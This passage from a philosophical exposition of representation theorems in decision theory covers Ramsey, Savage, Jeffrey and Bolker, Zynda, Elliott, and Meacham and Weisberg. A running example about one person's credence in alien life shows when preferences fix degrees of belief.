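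c(N) × 1 + (1 − c(N)) × 0 = c(N) × 0 + (1 − c(N)) × 1,

so c(N) = 0.5. This works only because she prefers the bed to the floor. If she had no preference between them, she would be indifferent between the gambles whatever her credence in N. As MacBride, Marion and colleagues (2023) point out in *Notes to Frank Ramsey*, the derivation also presupposes that her credences in N and its negation sum to 1. If both were 0.4, she would presumably be indifferent as well. So her indifference shows that she is equally confident in N and in its negation, and the assumption about the sum supplies the number 0.5.

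We can now use N as a fair coin. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose Mira likes the sofa a little less than before, and is indifferent between it and "bed if N, floor if not". That gamble has an expected utility of 0.5, so the sofa's utility is 0.5. Suppose her host also has a folding bed, and she is indifferent between it and "bed if N, sofa if not". The folding bed's utility is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. We can keep halving the intervals until the scale is as fine as we like.

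We can also extend the scale beyond the bed. If Mira is indifferent between "floor if N, host's room if not" and "sofa if N, bed if not", half the utility of the host's room equals half of (0.5 + 1), so the room has a utility of 1.5. MacBride and colleagues derive the general principle that such ties reveal equal differences in utility. Here, the difference between the floor and the sofa equals the difference between the bed and the host's room. Since these ties involve no numbers, they could ground the numbers we assign.

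With her utilities in hand, we can find her credence in alien life. Suppose she is indifferent between the folding bed and "bed if alien life, floor if not". Then

0.75 = c(A) × 1 + (1 − c(A)) × 0,

and her credence in alien life is 0.75. More generally, if she is indifferent between an outcome m and the gamble "b if A, w if not", and does not value b and w equally, then

c(A) = (U(m) − U(w)) / (U(b) − U(w)).

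This is the formula that gave 0/0 for the Zen monk, with any outcomes in place of money. The choice of zero and unit for the scale doesn't affect the result, because the formula divides one difference by another. If we put the floor at 32 and the bed at 50, the folding bed is at 45.5, and (45.5 − 32) / (50 − 32) is still 0.75.

Ramsey had to assume that the formula gives the same answer whichever outcomes we use. If Mira's credence is 0.75, then "bed if alien life, sofa if not" should have a utility of 0.875. If she values it at only 0.8, the formula gives a credence of (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6 instead of 0.75. The same assumption rules out the Mira who has a credence of 0.6 in alien life and 0.7 in its absence, if she values gambles accordingly. She would value "bed if alien life, floor if not" at 0.6 and the reverse gamble at 0.7. The formula gives a credence in alien life of 0.6 from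 the first gamble and (0.7 − 1) / (0 − 1) = 0.3 from the second.

Ramsey listed eight axioms but did not fully prove that they are enough. He thought working out the details would be like calculating to seven decimal places a result that is accurate only to two. Several of the axioms are strong. One requires that a suitable N exist, and another requires an outcome exactly halfway in value between any two others, so there must be infinitely many outcomes.

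### The gamble test for "above 0.5"

We can find out whether Mira's credence in alien life, c(A), exceeds 0.5 without using a proposition like N or an outcome halfway between two others. Suppose she prefers the bed to the floor, and prefers "bed if alien life, floor if not" to "floor if alien life, bed if not". If she maximises expected utility, c(A) must be greater than 1 − c(A), so it is above 0.5.

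The free choice between two tickets worked similarly, but a ticket pays only if somebody settles whether there is alien life. Ramsey's gamble gives Mira the bed if there is alien life, whether or not anyone ever finds out. But no one could offer her that gamble. Ramsey imagined an experimenter who has persuaded his subject that he has the power of the Almighty. Elliott (2017), in *Ramsey Without Ethical Neutrality*, shares Jeffrey's worry that believing this would drastically change the subject's other opinions. Richard Bradley has suggested asking the subject to choose as if the options were available. So it seems best to treat the test as being about how Mira ranks the gambles given her present opinions, not what she would do if somebody offered them.

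The test also assumes that the bed is better than the floor by the same amount whether or not there is alien life. She can still care whether there is alien life. If it would add 5 to her utility wherever she slept, it would add 5 × c(A) to the expected utility of both gambles, and her preference between them would stay the same. But suppose she would care less about comfort in an inhabited universe, so that the bed is better than the floor by 0.5 if there is alien life and by 1 if there isn't. If her credence in alien life is 0.6, getting the bed if there is alien life adds 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to her expected utility, and getting it if there isn't adds 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. She therefore prefers the reverse gamble, which gives her the bed if there is no alien life, even though her credence in alien life is above 0.5.

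### Propositions the agent does not care about

Ramsey called propositions like N ethically neutral, and he needed them to avoid this kind of distortion. Suppose we used a storm instead of N. Mira's credence in a storm is 0.5, but the roof leaks, so the floor has a utility of 0 on a dry night and −1 in a storm. The bed has a utility of 1 either way. "Bed if storm, floor if not" has an expected utility of 0.5, while "floor if storm, bed if not" has an expected utility of 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 1 = 0. Mira isn't indifferent between them, so we would wrongly conclude that her credence in a storm is not 0.5.

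Richard Bradley defines a neutral proposition as one that makes no difference to how much the agent values any other proposition. Elliott shows that for practically any agent, no proposition that could be true or false is even close to neutral in this sense. For example, if Mira prefers the bed to the floor, a coin's landing heads is not neutral for her. It affects how much she values the proposition that either the coin lands heads and she gets the bed, or it lands tails and she gets the floor, because combined with heads this proposition means that she gets the bed, and combined with tails that she gets the floor. Elliott uses a similar example, with $100,000 for heads and a kick in the shins for tails.

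Ramsey's own definition avoids the example by comparing whole possible worlds that differ only in whether N is true. But it relies on logical atomism, Wittgenstein's early view that the world consists of elementary facts, each of which could change while all the others stayed the same. Few philosophers now accept this. We could instead require N to be neutral only with respect to the outcomes in the gambles, but Elliott sees no good reason to think that most people have such a proposition. He asks whether someone without one would have no degrees of belief at all, which would be a strange consequence of a theory of what credences are.

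Elliott's own theorem avoids the problem by replacing identical outcomes with equally good ones. Suppose Mira finds the floor with a thick mat in a storm as good as the bare floor on a dry night, so that both have a utility of 0. We can offer her "bed if storm, bare floor if not" and "floor with mat if storm, bed if not". If z is her credence in a storm, the gambles have expected utilities of z and 1 − z, so she is indifferent between them only if z is 0.5. Her indifference would therefore identify a proposition in which she has a credence of 0.5, even though she cares a good deal about whether it is true.

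The theorem still assumes that we can always find equally good outcomes on both sides of some such proposition. Elliott thinks we usually can. For example, if a coin landed heads long ago, unnoticed and without consequences, a world in which it landed tails would normally be just as good. He admits that some worlds might have no equal in value. Some comparisons of utility differences would then be undefined, but the others would remain.

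Elliott's basic theorem also doesn't require credences to obey all the laws of probability. It allows Mira to be more confident in intelligent alien life than in alien life of any kind. Elliott considers this an advantage, since ordinary people's credences are plausibly incoherent. If we add that Mira doesn't care which half of a gamble is stated first, her credences in a proposition and its negation must sum to 1, which is enough to make sense of "above 0.5".

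### Savage's definition of "more probable than"

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage derives comparisons of probability before utilities, the reverse of Ramsey's order. He represents an act as a list of its consequences, one for each possible state of the world. One event is more probable than another for Mira if she would rather have a good prize depend on it. If she prefers the bed to the floor, alien life is more probable for her than rain tomorrow if and only if she prefers "bed if alien life, floor if not" to "bed if rain, floor if not". When the two events are alien life and its absence, Savage's definition is the same as the gamble test.

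This definition works only if Mira's preferences meet several conditions. She must rank all acts, and the ranking must not be circular. If two acts have the same consequence in some states, her preference between them must not depend on what that consequence is. Savage called this the sure-thing principle. Her ranking of consequences must be the same whichever event occurs, and replacing the bed and the floor with another pair of prizes must not change which event she bets on. She must also prefer at least one consequence to another.

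These conditions put events in order of probability, but we need a further one to get numbers. Savage assumes that if Mira prefers one act to another, she can divide the world into events so improbable that changing what either act yields in any one of them would not reverse her preference. For example, she could use a long series of coin tosses, since twenty tosses have more than a million possible sequences. She can then compare the probability of alien life with that of winning a lottery. If she considers alien life more probable than winning with 74 of 100 equally probable tickets, and less probable than winning with 76, her credence in alien life is between 0.74 and 0.76. Lotteries with more and more tickets narrow this range to a single number. Savage adds a technical axiom for acts with infinitely many possible consequences.

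Savage can do without a neutral proposition only because he assumes that consequences have the same utility in every state. Elliott objects that the utility of a swim in the sea depends on whether it is cold out and whether there are sharks. Savage also needs acts that have the same consequence in every state, so Mira would have to rank an act that gives her a good night in the bed even if the house burns down. Another problem, according to Elliott's more recent account, is that Savage's credences do not cover the agent's own acts or their consequences. Mira would therefore have a credence that the other guest will stay away, but none that she will sleep in the bed.

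### What "unique" means

Ramsey's and Savage's theorems have the same general form. If an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, there is a credence function and a utility function such that she prefers one option to another exactly when it has greater expected utility. The credence function is unique, and the utility function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. We can rescale Mira's utilities, as we convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, and still represent the same preferences. But if her credence in alien life is 0.75 in one such representation, it is 0.75 in all of them.

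The theorems establish this uniqueness only among representations that combine credences and utilities by the expected utility rule, with credences between 0 and 1. A different rule could fit different numbers to the same preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions are necessary as well as sufficient for an expected utility representation, so an agent who violates them has no such representation. Ramsey's conditions are only sufficient, so an agent who lacks an outcome exactly halfway between two others might still have preferences that credences and utilities can represent.

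### Constructivism and Ramsey's causal reading

Even if the theorems apply to Mira, it does not follow that the function assigning 0.75 to alien life describes her actual confidence. Schwarz identifies a similar assumption in a common argument for maximising expected utility. The argument is that rational preferences satisfy the axioms, that some utility function therefore represents them, and that this function is the agent's true utility function. The theorem proves only the second claim.

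Constructivists hold that the third is true by definition, because they think credences and utilities are only a way of representing patterns in preferences. On their view, Mira has a credence of 0.75 in alien life because this number, together with her other credences and utilities, represents a pattern in her preferences. Savage is the usual example of a constructivist. He thought a state of mind was irrelevant to his theory if it could show itself only in what people say when questioned. Patrick Maher gave a more flexible version in *Betting on Theories* (1993). He held that credences and utilities are correct if they belong to an interpretation that makes good sense of the person's preferences, and better sense than any rival does.

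Constructivism improves considerably on the idea that a credence is a betting rate. The whole pattern of Mira's preferences determines both her credences and her utilities, so the view doesn't rely on a single bet or need her utilities to define her credences. It explains why 0.75 is the right number for her, and why her credences in alien life and its absence sum to 1. In Schwarz's formulation, a credence function counts as making sense of her preferences only if it obeys the rules of probability. Whether Mira's credences are additive therefore depends on whether her preferences have the right structure.

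However, constructivism makes it harder to explain why Mira has these preferences. We would naturally say that she prefers "bed if alien life, floor if not" to the reverse because she is confident there is alien life. If her confidence is only a summary of her preferences, it can't cause them.

Ramsey kept this explanation. He wrote that the degree of a belief "is a causal property of it", roughly the extent to which we are prepared to act on it. He assumed a psychological theory on which people act in the way they think most likely to get them what they want. He knew the theory was not entirely accurate, but thought it could still be useful, like Newtonian mechanics. Given the theory, his method shows which numbers to assign to the beliefs and desires that produce a person's preferences.

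Scholars disagree about how far Ramsey himself went in this direction. He said that a degree of belief, like a time interval, has no precise meaning until we specify how to measure it. Elliott thinks this sounds like operationalism, the doctrine that a concept means no more than the procedure for measuring it, but he considers a causal reading more charitable. Richard Bradley denies that Ramsey was an operationalist, because Ramsey recognised that designing a procedure for measuring belief requires a rich prior conception of what belief is. Ramsey's view also changed. According to the summary accompanying his 1929 manuscript, *Probability and Partial Belief*, he replaced the psychological reading of probability with one on which probability is a consistency condition on the theory that we maximise expected utility.

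On both constructivism and the causal reading, Mira has a credence of 0.75 as long as her preferences satisfy the axioms. But a constructivist has to deny that two people could have all the same preferences and different credences. On the causal reading this might be possible, because different combinations of beliefs and desires could have the same effects.

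## Whether different credences can lie behind the same preferences

It is easy to describe two hypothetical people with all the same preferences but different credences. Ramsey's and Savage's theorems do not exclude this, because their uniqueness results assume the expected utility rule, a scale from 0 to 1 for credence and, in Savage's case, outcomes whose value does not vary with the state. If we drop one of these assumptions and compensate elsewhere, other credences fit the same preferences. *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (Zynda 2000) concluded that being representable as having subjective probabilities is not necessarily the same as having them.

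A change that only gives the 0.5 threshold a different number doesn't threaten the claim that Mira's credence in alien life exceeds 0.5, but a change that puts her on the other side of the threshold does.

### Rescaled credences

Zynda replaces the probability function p that fits an agent's preferences with 9p + 1. The new function runs from 1, for propositions the agent rules out, to 10, for propositions she is certain of. If p gives alien life 0.75 and its absence 0.25, the new function gives them 7.75 and 3.25. These sum to 11, but a certain proposition gets 10, so the new function is not additive.

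The usual formula for expected utility would give the wrong results with these numbers, so Zynda changes the formula too. For each event, we multiply the new number by the utility of the outcome and then subtract that utility once. With the bed at 1 and the floor at 0, "bed if alien life, floor if not" has a value of

(7.75 × 1 − 1) + (3.25 × 0 − 0) = 6.75.

Mira would get the folding bed for certain, and its utility is 0.75, so the new formula gives it a value of 10 × 0.75 − 0.75 = 6.75. She is therefore still indifferent between the two options. The new formula always gives nine times the expected utility, so it never changes the order of her options.

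Read literally, "above 0.5" is now true of every proposition, including those Mira rules out. But the midpoint has also moved, from 0.5 to 5.5, and her credence of 7.75 in alien life is still above it. She is also still more confident in alien life than in its absence.

Elliott (2026), in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, adds an example with a nonlinear scale, which replaces each credence p with 10 to the power p. The numbers again run from 1 to 10, but we combine those for incompatible propositions by multiplying instead of adding. Mira's 0.75 and 0.25 become about 5.62 and 1.78, whose product is 10. To value an act, we raise the number for each event to the power of the utility she would get if it occurred, and multiply the results. This also preserves all her preferences.

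On this scale the threshold is about 3.16, the square root of 10, because a proposition and its negation both have that number when she is equally confident in them. A credence of 0.7 becomes about 5.01, which is above the threshold but below 5.5, the midpoint between 1 and 10. So to locate the threshold, we need to know how the numbers for a proposition and its negation combine, as well as the numbers for certainty and for ruling something out.

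### Confidence and attitudes to risk

It is harder to dismiss an alternative as a change of scale if it credits Mira with a further psychological trait. John Quiggin, Lara Buchak and others have developed theories on which an agent has an attitude to risk in addition to her credences and utilities. In these rank-dependent theories, a risk function r turns each credence into a weight between 0 and 1. It leaves 0 and 1 unchanged and gives greater weights to greater credences. If an act has two possible outcomes, its value is

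U(worse) + r(credence in getting the better) × (U(better) − U(worse)).

We start with the least the agent could get and add the possible improvement multiplied by its weight. If r leaves every number unchanged and her credences are additive, the result is expected utility.

Suppose Mira's credence is 0.45 that there is alien life and 0.35 that there is none, and her risk function turns these into 0.55 and 0.45. She values "bed if alien life, floor if not" at 0.55 and the reverse gamble at 0.45. Her optimism about gambles exactly offsets her low credences, so an expected utility maximiser with a credence of 0.55 in alien life would value both gambles the same way. We can extend the match to all of Mira's preferences by choosing her other credences so that her risk function turns each one into the maximiser's credence in the same proposition.

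Here the order stays the same but the number falls below 0.5. This is possible only because 0.45 and 0.35 sum to 0.8 rather than 1. If Mira's credences must be additive and keep their order, her credence in alien life has to be above 0.5, but its exact value can still vary. Suppose there are only three states: alien life, no alien life with rain tomorrow, and no alien life without rain. An expected utility maximiser might give them credences of 0.55, 0.25 and 0.2. Credences of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 put every combination of these states in the same order, so some risk function turns the second set of credences into the first.

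If Mira's credence in alien life is 0.7, we would expect her to choose a ticket that pays $1 if there is alien life over one that pays $2 if there is none. But her risk function turns 0.7 into 0.55 and 0.3 into 0.45. Since each dollar is worth the same to her, she values the tickets at 0.55 and 0.9 and chooses the second. A richer set of states would rule out this alternative. If Mira also has opinions about long series of coin tosses, as Savage assumes, only one additive function fits the way she ranks events by confidence.

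### When outcomes matter more in some states

Mira failed the gamble test when she cared less about comfort in an inhabited universe. She can also pass it with a credence below 0.5. Suppose her credence in alien life is 0.4, but where she sleeps matters twice as much to her if there is alien life. The bed, the sofa and the floor then have utilities of 2, 1.2 and 0 if there is alien life, and 1, 0.6 and 0 if there isn't. The expected utility of "bed if alien life, floor if not" is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, and that of the reverse gamble is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so she prefers the gamble on alien life even though she thinks there probably isn't any.

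Savage's method assumes that the bed is worth the same to Mira whether or not there is alien life, so it attributes the whole difference to her credences. It assigns her a credence in alien life of 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6), or about 0.57. Mira is actually more confident that there is no alien life, so the method is wrong about which possibility she finds more likely, as well as about the number.

More tests of the same kind would not expose the mistake. When alien life doubles the value of every prize, Mira satisfies all of Savage's conditions, and his theorem yields the wrong credence as the unique one. Her preferences would reveal the mistake if alien life doubled the value of the bed but left the sofa and the floor as they were. She would then bet on alien life when the prize was the bed (0.8 against 0.6) but on its absence when the prize was the sofa (0.24 against 0.36), which would violate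 Savage's condition that changing the prizes must not change which event she bets on.

The trick works for nearly any credences. Let p(s) be the probability that Savage's method assigns to a state s, let u(x) be the utility it assigns to an outcome x, and let c(s) be any other probability for that state. We only have to define a new utility for each outcome in each state:

v(x, s) = (p(s) / c(s)) × u(x).

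When we multiply v(x, s) by c(s), the c(s) cancels and we get p(s) × u(x), as before, so every act keeps its value. Mira could even have a credence of 0.01 in alien life, provided her comfort mattered 132 times as much if alien life existed. The only restriction is that c must not be zero for any state where p is positive. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane stated this conclusion in the title of a 1990 paper, *When Fair Betting Odds Are Not Degrees of Belief*.

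One might ask what it means to say that a bed is worth twice as much to Mira in an inhabited universe. She can choose where to sleep but not whether there is alien life, and each of Savage's acts gives her an outcome in both cases. So none of her preferences between acts compares a bed in an inhabited universe with a bed in an empty one. A theory that let her rank these two possibilities directly might seem to solve the problem.

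### Jeffrey's theory

Richard Jeffrey developed such a theory in *The Logic of Decision*, first published in 1965. Mira ranks propositions by how much she would welcome the news that they were true. She can prefer alien life to its absence, and alien life with a bed to alien life without one. Her own acts are propositions too, so she can have a credence that she will sleep in the bed, which Savage's theory did not allow.

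Let P be her probability function and V her desirability function, which measures how good each proposition would be as news. If X and Y are incompatible, the desirability of "X or Y" is the average of theirs, weighted by probability:

V(X or Y) = (P(X)V(X) + P(Y)V(Y)) / (P(X) + P(Y)).

We can assign desirability 0 to a proposition that is certain to be true, since it is not news. Good news then has positive desirability and bad news has negative desirability.

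The mathematician Ethan Bolker found that many different pairs of functions can represent the same preferences in this theory. We can choose a constant k and define

P′(X) = P(X) × (1 + kV(X)) and V′(X) = V(X) / (1 + kV(X)).

If k is positive, this makes good news more probable and bad news less probable. Here are the results for Mira when k is 0.2:

| | P | V | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien life | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
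| No alien life | 0.52 | −0.48 | 0.47 | −0.53 |

P′ obeys the laws of probability as long as 1 + kV(X) is always positive. P(X)V(X) is additive for incompatible propositions because of the averaging rule, and P′(X) is P(X) plus k times that product, so it is additive as well. A proposition that is certain has a desirability of 0, so its probability stays at 1. V′ obeys the averaging rule because P′(X)V′(X) always equals P(X)V(X). V′ also puts propositions in the same order as V, because V / (1 + kV) increases whenever V does.

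So Mira is slightly doubtful that alien life exists on one description and slightly confident that it does on the other. Both descriptions use additive numbers from 0 to 1 and the same decision rule. This makes the case more troubling than Zynda's rescaling, since we cannot rule out either description by insisting on the probability axioms or on the usual way of combining credences with desires.

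Mira's other desires may still rule out one of them. If k is 0.2, a proposition with desirability −6 would have a negative probability, because 1 + 0.2 × (−6) = −0.2. The transformation therefore works only if every proposition has a desirability above −5 for her. If there is no limit to how good or how bad things could be for her, every k except 0 makes some probability negative, so P is unique.

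Ruling out credences above 0.5 requires less than that. P′(A) exceeds 0.5 only if k is greater than about 0.08. A single proposition with a desirability of −12.48 or lower would exclude every such k, so all the remaining probability functions would give alien life a probability below 0.5. Such a proposition would be at least 26 times as bad as the news that there is no alien life, which isn't much to require if Mira is only mildly curious about aliens. Still, it seems odd that whether she has a definite opinion about them should depend on how badly she wants to avoid torture.

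The transformation also leaves the probability of a proposition unchanged if its desirability is 0. If Mira doesn't care whether the number of stars is even, her credence that it is even is the same in every representation. Her credences can differ between representations only for propositions she would be glad or sorry to learn.

In *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), Joyce argues, in connection with Bolker's theorem, that it is a mistake to reduce the laws of rational belief to laws of preference. He supplements the agent's preference ranking with a ranking of propositions by how confident she is in them. If Mira is more confident that there is no alien life than that there is, this excludes the description that gives alien life a probability of 0.53. A complete confidence ranking that meets suitable conditions excludes every alternative to P, because any nonzero k reverses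 the order of some pair of propositions that are close in probability but differ in desirability.

This remedy also helps with state-dependent utility, since Mira's greater confidence in the absence of alien life excludes a credence of 0.57 in alien life. It doesn't exclude Zynda's rescaled numbers, or credences of 0.45 and 0.35 with a risk function, because these keep her confidence in the same order. It also has a drawback for constructivists, who wanted to derive facts about confidence from preferences, because Joyce's comparisons of confidence are additional facts about the agent.

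### Weak realism and the probability axioms

Zynda thought that someone who wants to defend the probability axioms with representation theorems could deny that attributions of credence describe anything real, treat them as purely qualitative, or find some other reason, such as simplicity, to regard the probabilistic description as the only true one.

Zynda's own view combines the first two options. According to *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, Zynda's "weak realism" treats as real at most what is common to all the credence functions that could produce the agent's preferences when combined with some representation of value. Zynda argued that these functions share only an order, so degree of belief becomes a "purely ordinal notion". On this view, it would be a fact about Mira that she is more confident in alien life than in its absence, but the number 0.55 would mean nothing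 more than that. Zynda accepted Maher's idea that credences and utilities are essentially a device for interpreting preferences.

If we allow the utility of an outcome to vary with the state, however, Zynda's principle leaves much less than an ordering of credences. Credences of 0.4 and 0.57 in alien life can both produce Mira's preferences, but only the second makes alien life more probable than not. So if we apply the principle consistently, it seems that not even this comparison is real.

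Elliott also objects to the principle itself. The additive and multiplicative scales of length do not have addition in common, yet adding lengths in metres represents something real about rods. What the numbers mean depends on their format, so we can't find out what is real by asking which properties all formats share.

In his 2008 reply to Zynda, Hájek insisted on defining probabilism, the thesis that rational credences obey the laws of probability, by Kolmogorov's axioms. These require additivity, so a function like 9p + 1, which is not additive, isn't a probability function. Hájek himself called this reply perhaps "flat-footed".

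Hájek's reply seems to miss the point, for a reason Elliott gives. Only functions can obey Kolmogorov's axioms, and Mira's credences are not functions. Elliott thinks they are probably patterns of connections between neurons, identified by their role in relation to evidence and behaviour. Probabilism should therefore require only that some probability function can accurately represent a rational person's credences. This allows another function to represent them accurately too, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit can both accurately represent the same temperature. Hájek must also assume that only one numerical representation can be correct. Even if we grant him this, both of Mira's functions in Jeffrey's theory satisfy Kolmogorov's axioms, so we can't use the axioms to determine which is hers.

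A constructivist can accept all these alternatives without having to decide which is true. If credences and utilities are only a way of representing preferences, two descriptions that represent the same preferences are equivalent. We might adopt the convention of always using additive credences and utilities that do not vary with the state, which would make Mira's credence 0.57. On this view, it would make no sense to add that she is really doubtful about alien life and cares more about comfort if alien life exists.

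This is consistent, but hard to believe. One person might doubt that there is alien life, and would care more about comfort if there were. Another might think there probably is alien life, and would care about comfort equally either way. News that alien life had been discovered would presumably surprise the first person more. A constructivist has to deny this difference unless it appears in their preferences. The convention also doesn't help in Jeffrey's theory, because both of Mira's probability functions follow the usual rules.

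### When two descriptions fit one psychology

Someone who thinks that credences are real and help to cause preferences needs to distinguish changes of notation from differences of opinion. Elliott distinguishes three kinds of realism by how they make this distinction. Numerical realists hold that at most one credence function correctly represents an agent's credences, so even multiplying a function p by 10 changes its meaning. Elliott calls this "The bad view" in a set of slides.

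Scalar realists allow us to change the unit of credence. Utility is usually measured on an interval scale because the choice of zero and unit never affects the order of expected utilities, and scalar realists apply the same reasoning to credence. If we multiply all of an agent's credences by 10 and change nothing else, the order of expected utilities stays the same. But if we replace each credence p with 9p + 1 and keep the same formula for expected utility, we no longer get her preferences, so scalar realists conclude that the new function must represent a different psychology.

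Elliott, who defends structural realism, thinks the mistake is to keep the old formula. He illustrates this with Hooke's law, on which the force needed to stretch a spring is its stiffness multiplied by the distance stretched. On a multiplicative scale of length, a distance of zero has the number 1. The old formula then implies that holding an unstretched spring at rest takes a force equal to its stiffness. We get this result because we changed how we represent length without rewriting the law to match. Likewise, Zynda's formula might express the ordinary relation between credence, utility and preference in another notation.

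But if we could rewrite the formula however we liked, every description that fits Mira's preferences would be equivalent, and structural realism would be no different from constructivism. Elliott therefore proposes a criterion. He takes a decision theory to consist of a formula for valuing acts, the rule that agents prefer acts with higher values, and limits on the formula's inputs. In expected utility theory, the inputs are a credence function and a utility function, and any permitted credences can be combined with any permitted utilities. Elliott thinks this freedom represents the idea that beliefs and desires are independent causes of preferences.

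Two theories with the same number of inputs have the same structure if we can translate between them in a particular way:

- There is a reversible translation for each input, and it does not depend on the other inputs. We must be able to translate Mira's credences without looking at her utilities.
- The translation follows one fixed rule for numbers. If two propositions have the same credence before the translation, they have the same one after it.
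- The translated inputs always produce the same preferences as the originals.

Two descriptions then represent the same psychology if such a translation turns one into the other. Zynda's rescaling, which multiplies each credence by 9, adds 1, and leaves utilities as they are, meets all three conditions. So does the version with powers of 10. We could even measure Mira's doubt instead of her confidence, by subtracting each credence from 1. Her credence of 0.75 in alien life would become a doubt of 0.25, and "above 0.5" would become "below 0.5". Nothing about Mira would change, so two representations of the same credences can even put the numbers in opposite orders.

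The rank-dependent description is harder to interpret because it has an additional input, the risk function. On what Elliott calls the standard interpretation, expected utility theory is the special case in which this function leaves credences unchanged. Mira would then be in a different psychological state if she had credences of 0.45 and 0.35 and a taste for risk than if she had credences of 0.55 and 0.45 and no such taste. But the credence and the risk function could also together describe in more detail what expected utility theory treats as a single state. On this interpretation, Mira's 0.45 is only part of the state that the simpler theory represents by 0.55. Elliott concludes that the 0.45 does not play the role of the 0.55 on either interpretation.

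So we can't tell from the number 0.45 alone whether we have a rival hypothesis about Mira. If the risk function is a fixed rule for decoding an unusual scale, the same for everyone, then 0.45 and 0.55 describe the same credence, as 7.75 and 0.75 did. But if Mira could become more cautious about gambles while staying exactly as confident in alien life, the function describes a trait of hers, and whether her credence is above 0.5 is a substantive question.

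State-dependent utility fails the criterion. In Savage's representation, the bed has a utility of 1 in every state. In the rival description, it has a utility of 2 if there is alien life and 1 if there isn't. No fixed rule can turn the single number 1 into both 2 and 1, so the descriptions represent different psychologies. An appendix to *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* qualifies this result, which depends on matching outcomes and events across the two theories in the natural way. An artificial matching might allow a different translation. Elliott would treat such a translation as a formal curiosity. That seems reasonable, but it means the criterion relies on some judgement about which matchings make sense.

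Elliott formulates the criterion for theories with independent inputs, and in Jeffrey's theory probability and desirability are not independent. If alien life has a desirability of 0.52, its absence one of −0.48 and a certain proposition one of 0, then the probability of alien life has to be 0.48, because only that weighting makes the average 0. We can get independent inputs by starting with probabilities and utilities for complete possible worlds and deriving the desirability of every other proposition from them. Bolker's transformation then violates the condition on credences, because the new probabilities also depend on how good the worlds are, so two worlds that had the same probability can end up with different ones. So if we extend the criterion in this way, a credence of 0.48 and a credence of 0.53 are different opinions, and Mira has at most one of them.

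The criterion can therefore show that two descriptions conflict, but not which is correct. If Mira's credence is 0.4 rather than 0.57, something other than her present preferences must make this so. A structural realist might point to how her preferences would change. If she stopped caring more about comfort in an inhabited universe but kept her credence of 0.4, she would start to prefer the gamble on the absence of alien life, by 0.6 to 0.4. Someone with a credence of 0.57 and constant utilities would still prefer the gamble on alien life. But as with the Zen monks, we can appeal to this difference only if there is already a fact about whether Mira's credence stayed the same while her desires changed.

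## Agents whose preferences break the axioms

Savage's theorem gives Mira a unique credence in alien life if her preferences satisfy his conditions, but none if they don't. Real people often violate the conditions, so anyone who defines credences with such a theorem has to explain how the definition applies to real people.

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that representation theorems cannot satisfactorily explain what makes it true that an agent has a given credence or utility. A representation theorem is a mathematical result about preferences, so we need a further assumption to connect its numbers with anyone's state of mind. They imagine that Sherlock Holmes, whose preferences satisfy all the theorem's conditions, suffers a blow to the head that gives him Moriarty's credences and utilities but leaves his preferences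 unchanged. He is now confident that a certain plan would endanger Irene Adler, and he wants her to be in danger, yet he still prefers to keep her safe. The theorem assigns him the same numbers as before, although they no longer match his credences and utilities.

A constructivist will answer that the story makes no sense, because credences and utilities cannot change while preferences stay the same. But this assumption needs a defence. Meacham and Weisberg think it must be either an empirical claim about people, which the evidence doesn't support, or a definition, in which case we have no reason to care about the thing defined.

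### Three repairs and a definition

Everyday behaviour makes it hard to believe the simplest empirical claim, that people's preferences satisfy the axioms and the resulting numbers describe their credences and utilities. Many of us would drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. We could invent utilities that make both choices optimal, but Meacham and Weisberg object that utility would then be whatever is left of a preference once we factor out belief. Nobody could fail to maximise expected utility, so advising anyone to do it would be pointless.

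Perhaps people's preferences come close enough to satisfying the conditions that the theorem's numbers are close to their credences. Scientists often use idealised models, but Meacham and Weisberg think a good one should fit better than its rivals at the same level of abstraction. Some psychological theories, including rank-dependent ones, predict choices better than expected utility theory does. An approximate fit also loses the precision that made the theorems attractive, though this matters less for whether a credence is above 0.5 than for its exact value. If Mira's credence is roughly 0.75, it is above 0.5, but if it is roughly 0.52, we can't tell.

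Another repair appeals to the preferences Mira would have if they satisfied the conditions. But her preferences could come to satisfy them in many ways. She might start maximising expected utility with her present credences, or she might acquire new credences or follow some other rule that happens to produce preferences satisfying the conditions. Meacham and Weisberg compare this repair to the claim that perfect utilitarians would have no bodily desires. We have no evidence for or against that claim.

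*A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents* (Elliott 2017) allows a more limited idealisation. We may imagine Mira sober, unhurried and neutral about risk, as long as making her so would not significantly change her credences and utilities. This condition excludes most of the troublesome possibilities. But it assumes that we can tell which changes would not affect her credences, so her idealised preferences cannot fully account for what those credences are.

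We could avoid empirical claims by defining "credence" as whatever number the theorem assigns. But evidence about people's preferences implies that most people have no credences in this sense. Some might defend the definition as an improved replacement for the ordinary notion. Meacham and Weisberg reply that a good replacement should apply to most of the same cases as the original.

They prefer to treat credence as a theoretical notion drawn from ordinary talk of confidence, and to let psychologists find out how it behaves, rather than conclude that people lack credences. Their argument is strongest against theorems that place conditions on all of an agent's preferences. If Mira breaks the conditions only when her options are complicated, her preferences among simpler options might still reveal her credences. Whether this third repair works depends on which of people's preferences break the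 conditions.

### Lotteries with stated chances

Maurice Allais described a famous violation in 1953. The first choice is between $1 million for certain and a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second. If we set the utility of getting nothing at 0, someone who maximises expected utility takes the certain million only if

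0.11 × U($1 million) > 0.10 × U($5 million),

and takes the 10% chance of $5 million only if the opposite is true.

In a 1998 study, Michael Birnbaum and Juan Navarrete asked people to choose between two lotteries. The first gave a 5% chance of $12, a 5% chance of $14 and a 90% chance of $96. The second gave a 10% chance of $12, a 5% chance of $90 and an 85% chance of $96. Most people chose the second, although the first offers at least as good a chance of winning any given amount or more.

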